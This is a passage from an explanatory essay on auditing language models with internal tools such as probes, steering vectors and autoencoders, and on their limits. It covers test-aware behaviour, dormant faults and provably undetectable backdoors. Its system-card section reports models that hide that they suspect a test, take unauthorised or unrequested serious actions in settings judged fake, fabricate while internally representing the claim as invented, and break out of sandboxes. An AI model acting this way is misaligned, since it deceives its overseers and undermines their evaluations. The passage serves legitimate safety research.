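The probe's advantage nearly disappeared for larger models. One with 4 billion weights answered 93.2% of the questions correctly, and the probe was right on 95.0%. The probe gave the right verdict on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 questions the model got wrong. But it was right on only about 22 more questions than the model overall, so it must have got about 30 wrong that the model got right.

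Internal access added more on a different task, in which an ant moved around a grid and the model had to check its final position. The small model again always answered "yes". On paths of two or three moves, the margin ranked a true position above a false one 59% of the time, compared with 70% for the probe. On paths of four to six moves, both were close to guessing, probably because the model had not worked out the position, so the probe had nothing to recover.

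Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions themselves and tried to predict which would be correct. For the 4-billion-weight model, a simple classifier that used only visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, scored 0.947 and a probe scored 0.818, on the same scale as Donnelly and colleagues' tools. They recommend comparing a probe with predictions from the outputs alone before claiming that a model has knowledge its outputs don't show.

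*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that an internal method often found substantial bias where a behavioural audit found little. For example, to test whether a model that screens job applications treats men and women differently, a behavioural audit might change the names on the applications and compare the decisions. The internal method instead steers the model's activations along a vector that represents gender and measures how the decisions change. To check that the bias was real, the researchers changed the inputs in a different way, and the bias then appeared in the model's outputs. Better inputs could therefore have found it from the start, but the auditors had no reason to think their first set was inadequate until the internal method gave a different result.

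### Internal readings in developers' safety reports

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model, and several now include evidence from inside the model. For the Claude Opus 4.6 report, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated their automated behavioural tests. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the report as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic concluded that the model might assist with misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested.

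Anthropic also gave a less worrying explanation. The model may consider whether a request is a test as part of recognising attempts at misuse, and so would do the same with real users. Suppressing the representation would then have disabled a safeguard that normally works. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the altered model will be more cooperative. It made the behavioural results less certain, which is useful to know but changes the assessment less than a new finding of danger would have.

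Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses a more open-ended method. A natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, produced notes on what the model seemed to be representing as it worked. An investigating agent looked for differences between these notes and what the model had written, and people reviewed the patterns it found.

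In some transcripts, the notes suggested that the model thought it was being tested, did not mention this, and behaved well. In others, it apparently recognised that the setting was fake and did something unauthorised anyway. In still others, it made something up while internally representing it as invented, or took a serious step the user had not requested while internally representing the user as having approved it.

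These readings can change what a test result means. If a model complies with a harmful request but represented the setting as fake, its compliance is weaker evidence that it would help a real criminal. But a model that is less careful whenever it believes a setting is fake will do harm if that belief is wrong. The same system card includes a separate behavioural test that measures how often the model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation is not real.

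Anthropic judged that the internal findings were consistent with those for earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment, so its overall verdict did not change. The method also started from behavioural evidence. The investigator read transcripts that the company's monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. The method could help explain those incidents but was unlikely to find a fault that had never caused one.

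According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the successors to these models more often say they suspect a test than any other recent Claude model does, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and tests by outside groups. Donnelly and colleagues' results are a reason not to give the interpretability evidence too much weight, at least where it concerns awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express.

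### Faults that stay inactive

Nearly all the internal tools described here read activations, which depend on the input. In *AuditBench*, the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle read activations from 50 general prompts, so they could show only what those prompts activated. Similarly, a thousand random sums would almost certainly not activate the part of the adding network that detects 777,777.

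A probe for that part would work well as a monitor, because it would raise an alarm when a user typed the number. But to build the probe, someone would have to know that the part existed, which Srivastava assumed in the calculation.

The weights contain the fault whether or not any input activates it, so a researcher who could read them would not need to find a prompt that triggers it. This may be feasible in a network as small as the adding ones. For large models, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. Reading the weights may also fail when someone has hidden a fault on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant triggers in certain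 simple kinds of classifier that no practical method can detect, even with all the weights and the training data.
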